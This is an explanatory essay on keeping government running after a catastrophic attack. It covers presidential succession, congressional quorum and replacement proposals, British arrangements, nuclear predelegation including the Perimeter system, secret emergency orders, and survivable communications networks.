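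Putting congressional leaders in the line of succession also raises political objections. If a speaker from the other party became president, that would reverse the result of the last election, which might give an assassin a motive. Congressional leaders can also have a personal stake in removing a president. In 1868 the Senate came within one vote of removing Andrew Johnson, who had no vice-president. Benjamin Wade, the president pro tempore, voted for removal and would have become president. The president pro tempore may also be very old, because the Senate fills the post by seniority. Strom Thurmond held it at 98. Bordewich adds that promoting the speaker would take a leader away from Congress during a crisis.

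Truman's democratic argument is somewhat weaker now. Voters in only one district elect the speaker to the House, and since 1967 the country has accepted vice-presidents whom the president nominates and Congress confirms. One of them, Gerald Ford, became president in 1974.

For command during an attack, the opponents have the better case. A cabinet line without bumping would leave less doubt about who was in charge, and no one could challenge an acting president's orders on the ground that a legislator had no right to the office. A second Continuity of Government Commission recommended such a line in the 2020s. Its central proposal would do more to fix the legal weakness than the physical one, because every successor would still be in Washington. If Congress won't remove its leaders from the line, Ornstein and Marshall would at least replace the speaker with the House leader of the president's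 own party. That would prevent a change of party but leave open whether the Constitution allows legislators to succeed.

### Rebuilding Congress

An acting president can command the armed forces without Congress, but only Congress can declare war, pass laws, approve new spending or confirm a new vice-president. Reconstitution, which means rebuilding normal government after continuity plans have been used, could take months for the House.

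The Constitution requires a quorum, meaning a majority of each chamber, for Congress to do business. It doesn't specify whether that means a majority of all seats or of living members. The House has long counted only members "chosen, sworn, and living". If 300 of its 435 members died, 68 of the 135 survivors would be a quorum under that method. If the Constitution requires a majority of all seats, the House would need 218 members and could not do business.

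Members who are injured rather than killed still count in the total used to set the quorum. If 250 members are in hospital and nobody has died, the quorum is still 218 on either method, but only 185 members can attend. In 2005 the House adopted a rule for a "provisional quorum", which lets it conduct business with fewer members after a catastrophe. In the Commission's story, five members are well enough to come to the chamber, and three of them make a quorum. They could elect a new speaker, who could then claim the presidency. Supporters of the rule say that the House must be able to meet whatever happens. Donna Shalala, who co-chaired the second Commission, told Congress that the rule was unconstitutional and unwise and that the House should repeal it.

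In most states the governor can fill a Senate vacancy with a temporary appointment, but House vacancies must be filled by election. A 2005 law requires states to hold special elections within 49 days of the speaker announcing more than 100 vacancies, but the record since 2002 suggests that meeting this deadline would be difficult. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuity of Congressional Representation* (2024), states filled 110 House vacancies by special election in that period, after an average of 136 days. Only four of these elections took place within 49 days, and in at least two of those the departing member had given months of notice. None of the 110 was held under the emergency law, so states might move faster if they had to, although they would also be organising the vote in a country under attack.

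Missing members of Congress are harder to replace than dead ones. When a plane carrying two representatives disappeared over Alaska in 1972, one seat took 141 days to fill and the other took 155. In 1969 a stroke disabled Senator Karl Mundt, who kept his seat for more than three years without returning to the Senate. Expulsion appears to be the only formal way to deal with a living but absent member before the next election.

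The first Commission proposed a constitutional amendment to allow temporary appointments after mass deaths or injuries. The second went further. Shalala (2022), in *Ensuring the Continuity of Congress*, set out its plan:

- Each member would provide a list of temporary replacements. Someone from the list would serve after any death, even an ordinary one, until a special election.
- If the dead and incapacitated together exceeded half of a chamber, replacements would also stand in for the incapacitated, who could return by declaring themselves able.
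- Congress could pass a law allowing it to meet remotely, as long as at least half of each chamber took part.

The Commission applied the plan to every death because, after an attack, it might take days to learn whether enough members had died to meet a threshold. Shalala also argued that quick replacement would discourage anyone from killing members of one party to change the majority. Opponents object that voters have always chosen House members, and that appointees would be a second class of member whose votes the public might not accept. The objection is serious, but an appointee would serve for a few months, and the alternative might be a handful of survivors legislating for the whole country.

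Reformers have made little progress. The Senate passed three amendments of this kind in the 1950s and 1960s, but none became law, and the full House voted one down after the September 11 attacks. In March 2024 Representative Derek Kilmer introduced a new version, under which each member would name at least five designees and the state's governor would choose one within ten days of the member's death. Kilmer's proposal went no further than the judiciary committee. William Timmons, a Republican, and Emanuel Cleaver, a Democrat, introduced a proposal with the same design on 2 July 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.J. Res. 199 (119th) Bill Overview* (2026) lists it as before the same committee. Both proposals apply only when a member dies, so neither would help if an attack left members alive but unable to attend. Bordewich reports that an effort to create a joint committee on continuity has also stalled.

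### State governments

Thirty-five state constitutions contain some version of a continuity clause that the federal government promoted at the height of the Cold War. The usual wording applies to emergencies caused by "enemy attack". It allows the legislature to arrange temporary successors for elected and appointed offices, and to take other measures needed to keep government running. Many versions also let the legislature depart from ordinary constitutional rules when following them would cause too much delay. Washington state's clause, for example, lets the legislature depart from the rules on where it meets and how many members make a quorum.

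Courts have rarely interpreted these clauses because legislatures have rarely used them. A missile strike would clearly count as an enemy attack. A foreign state's cyberattack on the power grid probably would too, but proving who was responsible might take weeks. It is less clear whether an AI system acting on nobody's orders would be an "enemy". Washington State's voters avoided much of this difficulty in 2019 by extending their clause to "catastrophic incidents". A state with the older wording could do the same, preferably before an attack, because the clause gives the power to the legislature, which might be unable to meet afterwards.

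### Britain, where the prime minister has no fixed successor

British law contains no list of people who take over from a prime minister. The monarch appoints whoever is most likely to command the confidence of the House of Commons, and a deputy prime minister has no automatic right to the job. When Boris Johnson went into intensive care in April 2020, he asked the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, to deputise for him, but Raab did not become prime minister. After an assassin killed Spencer Perceval on 11 May 1812, Lord Liverpool did not take office until 8 June. A modern cabinet would presumably agree on a caretaker much sooner. (Iran's constitution takes a third approach, giving a dead supreme leader's powers to a temporary council of three.)

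The British arrangement avoids several problems of the American one. Nobody can displace a caretaker simply by having a higher rank, and the choice of caretaker can depend on who is alive, competent and in contact. Much of the government can also carry on without a prime minister, because many laws give powers to "the Secretary of State", and any minister with that title can use them.

But the system depends on the survivors being able to talk to one another and to the monarch. An American colonel who can find out who is alive can usually work out whose orders to obey from a published list, while a British colonel has to wait for ministers to agree. The PYTHON plan would have scattered ministers in separate groups, and no law would have ranked one group above another.

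## Should authority to act be handed out in advance?

A government can avoid some of the problems of succession through predelegation, in which leaders authorize subordinates in advance to act if no lawful leader can be reached. A commander under attack then does not have to work out which of two rival secretaries is president. The risk is that an unelected officer might start a nuclear war because communications had failed. Most of the evidence concerns nuclear weapons, because the speed of a nuclear attack forced governments to face the question early.

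### The always/never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the "always/never" problem. As War on the Rocks summarises it, nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch without a lawful order. Measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other. A coded lock on a weapon, known as a permissive action link, stops a rogue crew from firing it. But if everyone who knows the code is dead, the lock also stops a loyal crew from retaliating. Giving the crew the code in advance would let them retaliate, but the lock would no longer stop them from firing without an order.

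In their 2017 chapter on nuclear and cyber command, *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add civilian control as an aim. Disciplined generals might respond to every real attack and ignore every false alarm, yet leave elected leaders with no say.

Governments can strike a different balance at different times. In the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, Vipin Narang suggests that some states may change how tightly they control their weapons as a crisis unfolds. The Soviet Union planned to do this with Perimeter, a backup system for ordering retaliation. The table compares it with three other answers to the dilemma.

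| Arrangement | Who holds authority | What triggers it | What a person must still decide | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's instructions | A few senior US commanders | A major attack, with no time or no means to consult the president | Whether the attack is real, and how to respond | A commander misreads events or exceeds the instructions |
| British letters of last resort | The prime minister, through a letter to each submarine captain | A strike that destroys the government and its means of sending orders | Whether such a strike has happened, and possibly whether to retaliate | The captain is wrong about the strike, or the letter is out of date |
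| Soviet Perimeter system | National leaders, then officers at a reserve command post | Advance activation, nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership | Whether to launch, though accounts differ | False signs of an attack coincide with a break in communications |
| US succession, with no automatic response | The president's lawful successor | The president's death or inability to serve | Whether to respond, and how | Nobody can reach the successor or agree on who it is |

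### Eisenhower's instructions

In late 1956, President Eisenhower gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers. He then approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and detailed instructions in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The instructions went to the heads of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range nuclear bombers, and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others.

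A commander's freedom to fire depended on the target. Documents that the National Security Archive later obtained show that commanders could fire almost automatically at incoming bombers, or at submarines about to launch missiles at the United States. Eisenhower thought this "a very much less serious matter" because the explosions would be some distance from civilians. In other cases, a commander had to "make every effort" to consult the president, as far as the survival of his command allowed.

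If the Soviet Union had attacked the United States and the president could not be reached, the head of Strategic Air Command was to order an attack on Soviet territory. If the attack was on US forces abroad, their commander could use nuclear weapons against the attackers, but not against the Soviet Union itself unless the United States was also under attack.

Burr's *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001) reproduces the text of the instructions, which is still partly secret. The instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas. If Warsaw Pact armies had overrun American troops in West Germany without using nuclear weapons, the US commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. His authority lasted "only until" he could communicate with the president or a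 lawful successor.

Eisenhower worked on the wording himself because he did not want anyone to assume the authority to use nuclear weapons "through accident or misinformation". He expected only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and he did not want them to pass the authority further down without his approval. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* describes a February 1957 draft that limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use to the president immediately.

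Despite these limits, McGeorge Bundy, a White House aide, warned President Kennedy in January 1961 that a commander who could not reach him might start a "thermonuclear holocaust" in response to a substantial Soviet military action. Kennedy left the instructions in force, including during the Cuban missile crisis. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, worried in 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, but in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version that was basically the same.

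A commander might also have exceeded his instructions deliberately. General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. The published instructions do not permit that. But as Feaver and Geers point out, a commander with predelegated authority has to be able to issue orders that look valid to everyone below him. Authentication would therefore not have shown his launch crews that he was exceeding his authority, because the order really would have come from their commander.

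Instructions written in advance can also become outdated. By 1968 a plan called Furtherance provided for "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China" if the president was dead or missing. A commander following it might have attacked a country that had done nothing. Johnson's advisers recommended changing the plan so that commanders could retaliate against only one of the two countries, and so that a conventional attack would not bring a nuclear response.

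The United States reportedly planned to revoke at least some of these arrangements in 1976, but Bruce Blair's research indicates that predelegation continued until at least the late 1980s. It is not publicly known whether any of it remains.

### Britain's letters of last resort

In Britain only the prime minister can authorise a nuclear launch, but in a crisis he or she may name deputies who can decide if the prime minister dies. Britain can therefore have a nuclear line of succession even though it has no fixed successor to the prime minister. Gower (2019) describes this system in *United Kingdom* using public information, though he once oversaw policy on it as a rear admiral at the Ministry of Defence.

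The letters are for a worse disaster, in which the deputies are also dead and communications are so badly damaged that a firing order might not get through. Soon after taking office, each prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the captains of the four missile submarines. According to Forces News, the letters are thought to contain one of four instructions: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgement, or join the American or Australian forces if possible. According to the Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics*, James Callaghan is the only former prime minister to have discussed his choice, and he favoured retaliation only as a last resort.

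Before opening the letter, the captain must complete a long series of checks to establish that Britain has suffered a devastating strike. The historian Peter Hennessy, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2007), pointed out that a captain can listen for broadcasts but cannot radio out to ask what has happened. A transmission could reveal the submarine's position.

The captain at least has time to investigate, because the submarine is hard to find and its missiles should survive while he does so. In peacetime the missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire. An American bomber commander in 1959, by contrast, might have lost his aircraft within minutes.

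Because the letters have to work when everyone ashore is dead, the missiles have no permissive action links. Gower infers that each submarine sails with all the information needed to launch. Preventing an unauthorised launch therefore depends heavily on the crew's discipline and procedures. A letter telling the captain to use his own judgement would also leave him with the whole decision.

The letter may not come from the current prime minister. One submarine sailed shortly before Tony Blair took office in 1997 and carried John Major's letter throughout its patrol, according to Naval Gazing (2026).

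Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024) argues that the prime minister's letters are probably less important than their reputation suggests. Their contents matter less for deterrence than their existence. An enemy who doesn't know what a letter says has to allow for an order to retaliate, so even a letter forbidding retaliation can help deter an attack.

### Perimeter and the "Dead Hand"

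Perimeter is often described as a machine, the "Dead Hand", that would launch a nuclear attack by itself if the Soviet leadership were destroyed. Blair's influential account in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) drew on interviews with people who had designed and operated the system. It describes a November 1984 test in which a radio station sent a launch order to a rocket carrying communications equipment. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a nuclear missile in its silo, and the missile launched. According to Blair, a small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures, but everything else was automatic.

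Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, describes Perimeter as a backup communications system. In Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), the procedure works roughly like this:

1. In peacetime, the missile forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. If national leaders suspect an attack, they can send a "preliminary command", which makes it possible to transmit a launch order but does not order a launch.
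3. The preliminary command also authorises a reserve command post to order a launch, but only after it has confirmed nuclear explosions and established that the leadership and the main military command post are gone.
4. The communications rockets can then carry the order directly to the missiles, bypassing the commanders in between.

The main dispute is over whether a person or a machine makes the decision at the reserve command post. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), General Andran Danilevich said that the Soviet military had considered an automatic trigger but stopped developing it because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several other former officials said that the trigger had been deployed, but for use only in a crisis.

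A 1985 document that appears in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) supports Danilevich. In it, Oleg Belyakov, a senior Communist Party official responsible for military industry, complained that a proposal for a fully automated system was not getting enough attention. He would hardly have done so if the system already existed. Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union never used an automatic mode and that a person would still have had to assess the situation. RAND, by contrast, describes Dead Hand as automated and says a false indication from it could lead to accidental war. Podvig's case is stronger for the Soviet period, though he does not know how much freedom the officers at the reserve post would have had.

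Two Russian specialists, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, said in a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether a warning was real. The explanation is flattering, but it fits Podvig's evidence that Soviet procedures generally called for retaliating only after nuclear weapons had exploded.

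Requiring both explosions and a loss of contact makes a mistake less likely, but, as with backup teams, a shared weakness could defeat both checks at once. Suppose there is a false sign of an explosion on one day in 10,000 and a harmless loss of contact on one day in 1,000. If the two are independent, they will coincide about once in 27,000 years:

10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million days

If a single fault or attacker caused both on one day in 100,000, that would happen about once in 270 years. These figures are invented. Perimeter's preliminary command would keep most such coincidences from mattering in peacetime, but they could matter a great deal in a crisis, when leaders might already have sent the command.

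### The American "dead man's switch"

On 11 July 2026 President Trump suggested that he had left standing orders for retaliation if Iran killed him. He posted that 1,000 missiles were "Locked and Loaded" and aimed at Iran, with thousands more to follow. But AP's *JD Vance would have final say on US response to Iran* reported that the United States has no "dead man's switch" that would retaliate automatically. If Trump were killed, Vice-President Vance would become commander-in-chief and could carry out Trump's wishes, respond in some other way or do nothing.

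Garrett Graff, who has written a history of US continuity planning, told the AP that there was good reason to doubt that such standing orders would be legal, because the authority to launch nuclear weapons would pass to the successor at once. Trump could lawfully tell Vance what he wanted, but Vance would not have to do it. Trump's post did not specifically mention nuclear weapons, and the White House did not immediately answer questions about his orders.

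Eisenhower's instructions applied only while commanders could not reach the president or a successor. Trump's claimed orders seem to go further, since they would determine the response even if Vance were available to decide.

The AP's account of the law of succession is well supported, but no news report can rule out secret instructions to commanders. During the 1964 election campaign, President Johnson denied that commanders had advance authority to use nuclear weapons, months after he had renewed it. The United States also delegated authority without automating it. Graff said that for 30 years of the Cold War, there was always a general in the air who could take over launch orders if Washington was lost.

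If Vance was missing or badly hurt, the gaps in succession law could delay any order for hours. That delay would matter less in a conflict with Iran than it would have in a war with the Soviet Union, because Iran could not destroy the American nuclear arsenal in the meantime.

### Does predelegation protect leaders?

Predelegation makes killing leaders less useful to an enemy, because retaliation would follow whether or not the president survived. Feaver and Geers add that predelegation costs almost nothing compared with building communications that could survive any attack. It also avoids relying on a surviving cabinet member who may know little about nuclear war plans.

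But an arrangement deters only enemies who know or suspect that it exists. Eisenhower's instructions remained secret until the early 1980s, although General Thomas Power, LeMay's successor, told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons. Britain did not officially disclose its last-resort procedures until 2008. Belyakov saw the problem in 1985 and wanted to notify the enemy of any fully automated system. Governments still have a reason to keep the details secret, since an enemy who knew them might find a way to defeat the system.

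Even if retaliation is certain, an enemy may still attack a country's leaders to capture a president, as in Caracas, or to stop the government from organising its defence.

Critics argue that predelegation can cause the war it is meant to prevent. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, contends that systems that let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis raise the risk of unintended escalation, even if neither side has crossed an established red line. Blair wanted the United States to revoke any predelegated authority to launch without civilian approval. Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, instead proposed a "delayed response option" that would put less time pressure on the president.

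The case for delegating authority in advance depends largely on whether the weapons would survive a delay. A force that could be destroyed within minutes may lose the ability to respond if it waits. A submarine that an enemy can't find loses little by waiting, and the delay gives its captain a chance to discover a mistake. The argument for early delegation is therefore much weaker for submarines than it was for bombers on exposed airfields.

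### Advance authority in a cyberattack

Cyberattacks create some of the same pressures, according to Feaver and Geers. They can be fast and surprising, and political leaders may not understand the technology well enough to make good decisions quickly. Some do their damage before even a local commander can respond, so the defence may have to be automated.

It is often much harder to tell who launched a cyberattack than who launched a missile, so a commander authorised in advance to strike back might hit the wrong country. Cyberattacks are also usually less destructive than nuclear war, which makes the risks of granting authority in advance harder to justify. Feaver and Geers therefore expect that any such authority will mostly cover defence.

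Defenders can often stop an attack without knowing who is behind it. In 2008, malicious software entered US Central Command's networks through a flash drive. Investigators suspected a foreign intelligence agency but could not be sure which one. The Pentagon still had to contain the infection, so it banned flash drives throughout the armed forces. It could have lifted the ban if it had misjudged the danger, but it could not have undone an attack on another country.

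Defensive measures can do harm. An operator who disconnects an infected network may cut off leaders who are using it to issue orders. It would be safer to give operators authority in advance to isolate particular systems for a limited time, and require them to report what they did.

### Secret orders for presidents

Continuity plans can also threaten the constitution they are meant to protect. Since the Eisenhower administration, officials have prepared "presidential emergency action documents", which are draft orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that a president can sign as soon as an emergency occurs. The president still decides whether to sign them, but without much of the debate that would normally come first.

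None of these documents has ever become public. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for more oversight of them, has reconstructed some of their contents from related records. Past versions authorised censorship, the detention of "dangerous persons", and searches under a general warrant. Some suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court. One measure would have stopped publication of the Federal Register, the official journal where the government publishes its orders.

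The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) draws on about 500 pages of records from a review that began under President George W. Bush in 2004. Another 6,000 pages remain secret. The number of emergency documents rose from 48 to 56. At least one concerned a wartime law that lets the president close or take over "any facility or station for wire communication", a phrase that a president might try to apply to the internet. The administration apparently added three more on the same subject. Shutting down networks might help contain a cyberattack, but it could also prevent legislators and journalists from challenging the president.

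The Brennan Center found no evidence that the Bush administration had told Congress about the review. The law requires the executive to inform at least some members of Congress about covert operations, but not about these documents. Nuclear predelegation also escaped public scrutiny. Feaver and Geers note that presidents are supposed to publish delegations of authority in the Federal Register but never did so for nuclear weapons.

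A president who wanted to seize or keep power unlawfully could exaggerate an emergency and sign orders that were already prepared. An official with a doubtful claim to the presidency after an attack could do the same. Congress might be unable to meet, and a junior official who received such an order would have no published version to check it against. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) warns that leaders who want to rule by decree may exploit crises or invent them. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) recalls Justice Robert Jackson's similar point in 1952 that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

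In March 2020, President Trump said that he had the right "to do a lot of things that people don't even know about". Goitein and her colleague Andrew Boyle, cited in Reason, suggested that he might have meant these documents, but that is speculation. The Nation's *Just How Far Can Trump Go in an Emergency?* claims that Vice-President Cheney and Defence Secretary Rumsfeld began to carry out policies of this kind within hours of the September 11 attacks. But the Brennan Center, which has studied the records closely, maintains that no president has ever put one of the documents into effect.

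Defenders of the documents can argue that an emergency is a bad time to start drafting orders. The government says they exist "to implement extraordinary presidential authority in response to extraordinary situations". Even the Brennan Center accepts that presidents may need greater powers and flexibility when events move quickly. Preparing orders in advance also gives lawyers time to correct them. In 2008 the Justice Department was revising one because of a recent Supreme Court decision, apparently the one that let prisoners at Guantanamo Bay challenge their detention. A draft order cannot give a president powers that the constitution withholds, although a court might act too late to stop a president from using it.

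This is a good reason to prepare the documents, but not to hide them from Congress. Selected members already receive secret information about covert operations, and they could review emergency orders under similar rules without revealing them to an enemy.

Members of both parties have proposed similar disclosure requirements. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, included one in the U.S. Senate's *REPUBLIC Act* (2024), and Democrats put one in the House's Protecting Our Democracy Act. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 8831* (2026), the latest version of the House bill went to committee in May 2026. In November, Somin's *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026) urged Congress to start limiting presidential emergency powers.

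## How do orders travel when ordinary networks fail?

Predelegation covers the moments when nobody can reach a commander. For anything else, such as calling off an attack or telling the public where to find clean water, a surviving leader needs a channel that still works. Hardened communications are links built to survive blast, electromagnetic pulse, jamming or the loss of public networks. Some depend on a few very tough transmitters, while others use so many cheap links that an enemy would struggle to destroy enough of them to stop messages getting through. Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, worked out the second approach in the early 1960s.

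### Baran's networks

Baran wanted several hundred military stations to be able to talk to one another after a nuclear attack. Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, compared three ways of connecting them:

- In a **centralised** network, every station connects to one hub. If the hub is destroyed, nobody can talk to anybody.
- In a **decentralised** network, several hubs each serve a cluster of stations, and links join the hubs. Losing a few hubs cuts off whole clusters.
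- In a **distributed** network, each station connects to several neighbours, like the knots in a fishing net, and there is no hub.

He measured how well connected a network was by its "redundancy level", roughly the number of links divided by the number of stations. Level 1 is the minimum needed to connect every station. At level 3, a typical station has about six neighbours, because each link joins two stations.

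Baran then simulated attacks on an 18-by-18 grid of 324 stations, giving every station the same chance of being destroyed. He counted a station as a success only if it survived and stayed in contact with the largest group of survivors, so small isolated groups counted as lost. If each station has a 50 per cent chance of destruction, about half will be destroyed however good the network is. But at level 3, nearly all the survivors of even a very heavy attack could still reach one another.

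The network held up well until the damage reached a certain point, and then it fell apart quickly. Later mathematical work on very large grids quantifies that point. If each station has four neighbours (level 2), the survivors split into small islands once random attacks have destroyed about 41 per cent of the stations. With six neighbours this happens at 50 per cent, and with eight at about 59 per cent. A planner can therefore choose a level to suit the expected attack, and Baran found that adding more links beyond that gained little.

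Splitting the network on purpose would also have been expensive. Baran considered an enemy who tries to cut all 32 links between its two halves, using weapons that each have a 50 per cent chance of destroying their target. It would take 288 weapons, or nine for each link, to be reasonably sure:

(1 − 0.5⁹)³² ≈ 0.94

Missing a single link, or not knowing about it, would leave the halves connected.

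If all the stations were intact, the links between them could be out of action half the time without much harm. This let Baran propose cheap microwave relays on short towers about 20 miles apart, with little of the standby equipment that telephone companies paid for.

### How a message finds its way

A network without a hub has nobody to direct traffic, so each station has to work out routes for itself. Baran's method, which engineers now call packet switching, works roughly like this:

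1. The sender's equipment cuts the message into standard blocks of about 1,024 bits. Each block carries the sender's and recipient's addresses, a check for errors, and a count of how many times stations have passed it on.
2. Each station stores an incoming block briefly and reads the count. If a block from Denver arrives over the northern link after four hops, Denver is probably about four hops away in that direction.
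3. The station sends blocks for Denver out over whichever link has recently looked shortest. If that link is busy or dead, it immediately uses the next best.
4. The counts change as the attack goes on, so stations gradually forget old routes and learn new ones.
5. The recipient's equipment puts the blocks back in order.

Stations pass blocks on as fast as they can, hence the term "hot-potato" in the title of a companion study, *Digital Simulation of Hot-Potato Routing in a Broadband Distributed Communications Network* (Boehm and Baran, 1964).

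The usual alternative to choosing routes during the attack was to give each pair of stations a few separate routes, fixed in advance. Baran's simulations showed that this lost much more contact. Suppose a fixed route passes through nine relay stations, each with an 80 per cent chance of surviving. The whole route then has only about a 13 per cent chance of surviving (0.8⁹), and with three such routes, the chance that at least one survives is still only about 35 per cent. A network that chooses routes during the attack can combine the surviving pieces of all three.

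These results assume that stations fail independently, as *On Distributed Communications Networks* (Baran, 1962) states explicitly. The assumption roughly holds when bombs fall on scattered sites, but not when every station runs the same faulty software.

On 27 October 1980, a common-cause failure disabled ARPANET, an early packet network funded by the US Defense Department. Faulty hardware corrupted a few routine status messages from one node. Because of how the software compared their serial numbers, each corrupted message looked newer than the last, so every node kept passing them round in an endless loop and had no capacity left for ordinary traffic. The whole network was unusable for several hours, although almost all of its machines and cables were working. More links would not have helped, and the same kind of failure would have threatened Reagan's mobile teams.

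### Was the internet built to survive nuclear war?

The internet was not built to survive a nuclear attack. People often say it was because they confuse Baran's network with ARPANET, the internet's direct ancestor. Baran worked for RAND on an air force contract. He expected to spend $23.7 million by the end of final testing, according to a schedule reproduced in Living Internet's *Paul Baran Invents Packet Switching*. The Pentagon wanted to give the job to an agency that Baran thought would botch it, so he advised against going ahead, and nobody built the network.

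ARPANET began operating in 1969 for a more ordinary purpose, to let researchers use one another's expensive computers. Its planners drew on Baran's ideas about distributed networks, as Calvin University's *Distributed Networks* recounts. They also learned about packet switching from Donald Davies, a British computer scientist who had invented it independently while thinking about how people share computers. Most ARPANET sites had only two or three links, about half as many as Baran's level 3 required.

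In the 1970s the Defense Department paid for the protocols that join separate networks into an internet. David Clark, one of their main architects, later listed survival despite the loss of networks or relay points as the second goal of the design. The protocols can route traffic around damage if another path exists. But commercial companies later laid the cables, and they had good reasons to put them in the same places. *InterTubes* (2015), by Ramakrishnan Durairajan and colleagues, mapped long-distance fibre in the United States and found that about 90 per cent of the conduits carried cables for at least two major providers, and more than half for at least four. A government office that buys backup service from a second company may therefore still depend on cables in the same trench.

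### Radio, satellites and aircraft

Out-of-band communications are channels that do not depend on the network under attack. The military has several, and each fails in a different way. The figures below are rounded and describe publicly described systems.

| Link | Range | Data rate | Power needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low frequency (VLF) radio | Thousands of kilometres, and some tens of metres into seawater | About 50 to 200 bits per second | About a megawatt for a large shore station | Enormous fixed antennas, and submarines can't reply on it |
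| High frequency (HF) radio | Tens to thousands of kilometres | About 75 to 10,000 bits per second on an ordinary channel | 100 watts to several kilowatts | Solar storms and nuclear explosions disturb the upper atmosphere, which reflects the signal |
| Protected military satellites | Most of the globe | From 75 bits to about 8 million bits per second | A vehicle's generator can run a small terminal | Few satellites, which need ground sites and special terminals |
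| Airborne command posts and relays | About 400 kilometres directly to the ground, and much further by satellite or VLF | Depends on the radio in use | Jet fuel | Limited time in the air, and a need for runways, tankers and crews |

A page of text of about 2,000 characters is 16,000 bits. VLF radio, at 50 bits per second, takes more than five minutes to send it, whereas a protected satellite can send it in a few thousandths of a second. VLF is good for short coded orders to submarines but too slow for a discussion. A leader who has only VLF can order an attack but can't find out what it has done or negotiate its end. Much of what President Carter in 1980 wanted survivors to be able to do required at least a voice link, which needs around 2,400 bits per second.

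High-frequency (HF) radio is the easiest link to improvise. The signal bounces off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, so two operators on different continents can talk without a cable, satellite or relay. Each needs a radio, a car battery and a length of wire for an antenna. They also need to know which frequencies will work at that hour, because the ionosphere changes between day and night, though modern sets find a usable frequency automatically. Anyone with direction-finding equipment can detect where a signal is coming from.

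The protected satellites, which the Pentagon calls Advanced Extremely High Frequency, resist jamming with narrow beams and signals that hop rapidly between frequencies. They can also pass messages directly to one another, so a message can cross the world without a ground relay. But ground sites still control them. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, told Novelly (2026), in *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’*, that attacks on military bases in the 2026 Iran war hit key radars. Commercial satellite networks also have weak points on the ground, as the hacking of Viasat's modems showed at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

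Aircraft can also relay orders, and they are harder to hit than fixed sites because they move. In its TACAMO role, the US Navy's E-6B sends orders to missile submarines by VLF radio, trailing a wire several kilometres long as an antenna. In its Looking Glass role, it carries a battle staff who can take over if command posts on the ground are lost. The air force's E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, is a larger flying headquarters for the president and senior officials.

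From the 1960s until 1991, the United States also kept some missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads, a simpler counterpart of the Soviet Perimeter rockets. In the 1980s the air force began building the Ground Wave Emergency Network, a chain of unmanned relay towers that passed packets to one another by low-frequency radio. It was the closest of all these systems to Baran's design, but towns objected to the towers, and the air force gave it up in the 1990s.

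### Replacing the old links

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the network carrying US nuclear orders has about 250 ground, space and airborne systems. The Pentagon is replacing many of them. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon's High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul* puts the cost at about $154 billion from 2025 to 2034.

The navy plans to move the submarine relay to the E-130J, a modified C-130 transport plane, and asked for $1.2 billion for this work in the 2026 financial year. The E-130J won't do the Looking Glass job. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then in charge of US nuclear forces, said that a study would help determine what happens to that job. The Congressional Research Service reports that upgrades should keep the E-6B flying until 2038. If different aircraft did the two jobs, one mechanical fault could no longer stop both. But someone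 would have to pay for a second aircraft or decide that the new flying headquarters can do the Looking Glass job.

That headquarters will be another converted 747. Four aircraft are in Ohio for conversion under a $13 billion programme, and The Cipher Brief reports that the air force expects to receive the first in the early 2030s. New protected satellites are on a similar timetable. In 2025 the Space Force gave Boeing a $2.8 billion contract that covers the first two.

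Replacing 1980s equipment with modern digital systems should make the links faster and easier to repair. But many links could then share the same processors, software and suppliers, which varied more when each service built its own systems. An enemy who found a flaw in a shared component could affect several links at once, so the new system could be more vulnerable to hacking even if it withstands bombing better. Because the designs are secret, outsiders can't judge how well the Pentagon has dealt with this risk.

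### Electromagnetic pulse

When a nuclear weapon explodes high above the atmosphere, its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules, and the earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which produces a burst of radio energy across a large part of a continent. Engineers divide the resulting pulse into three parts:

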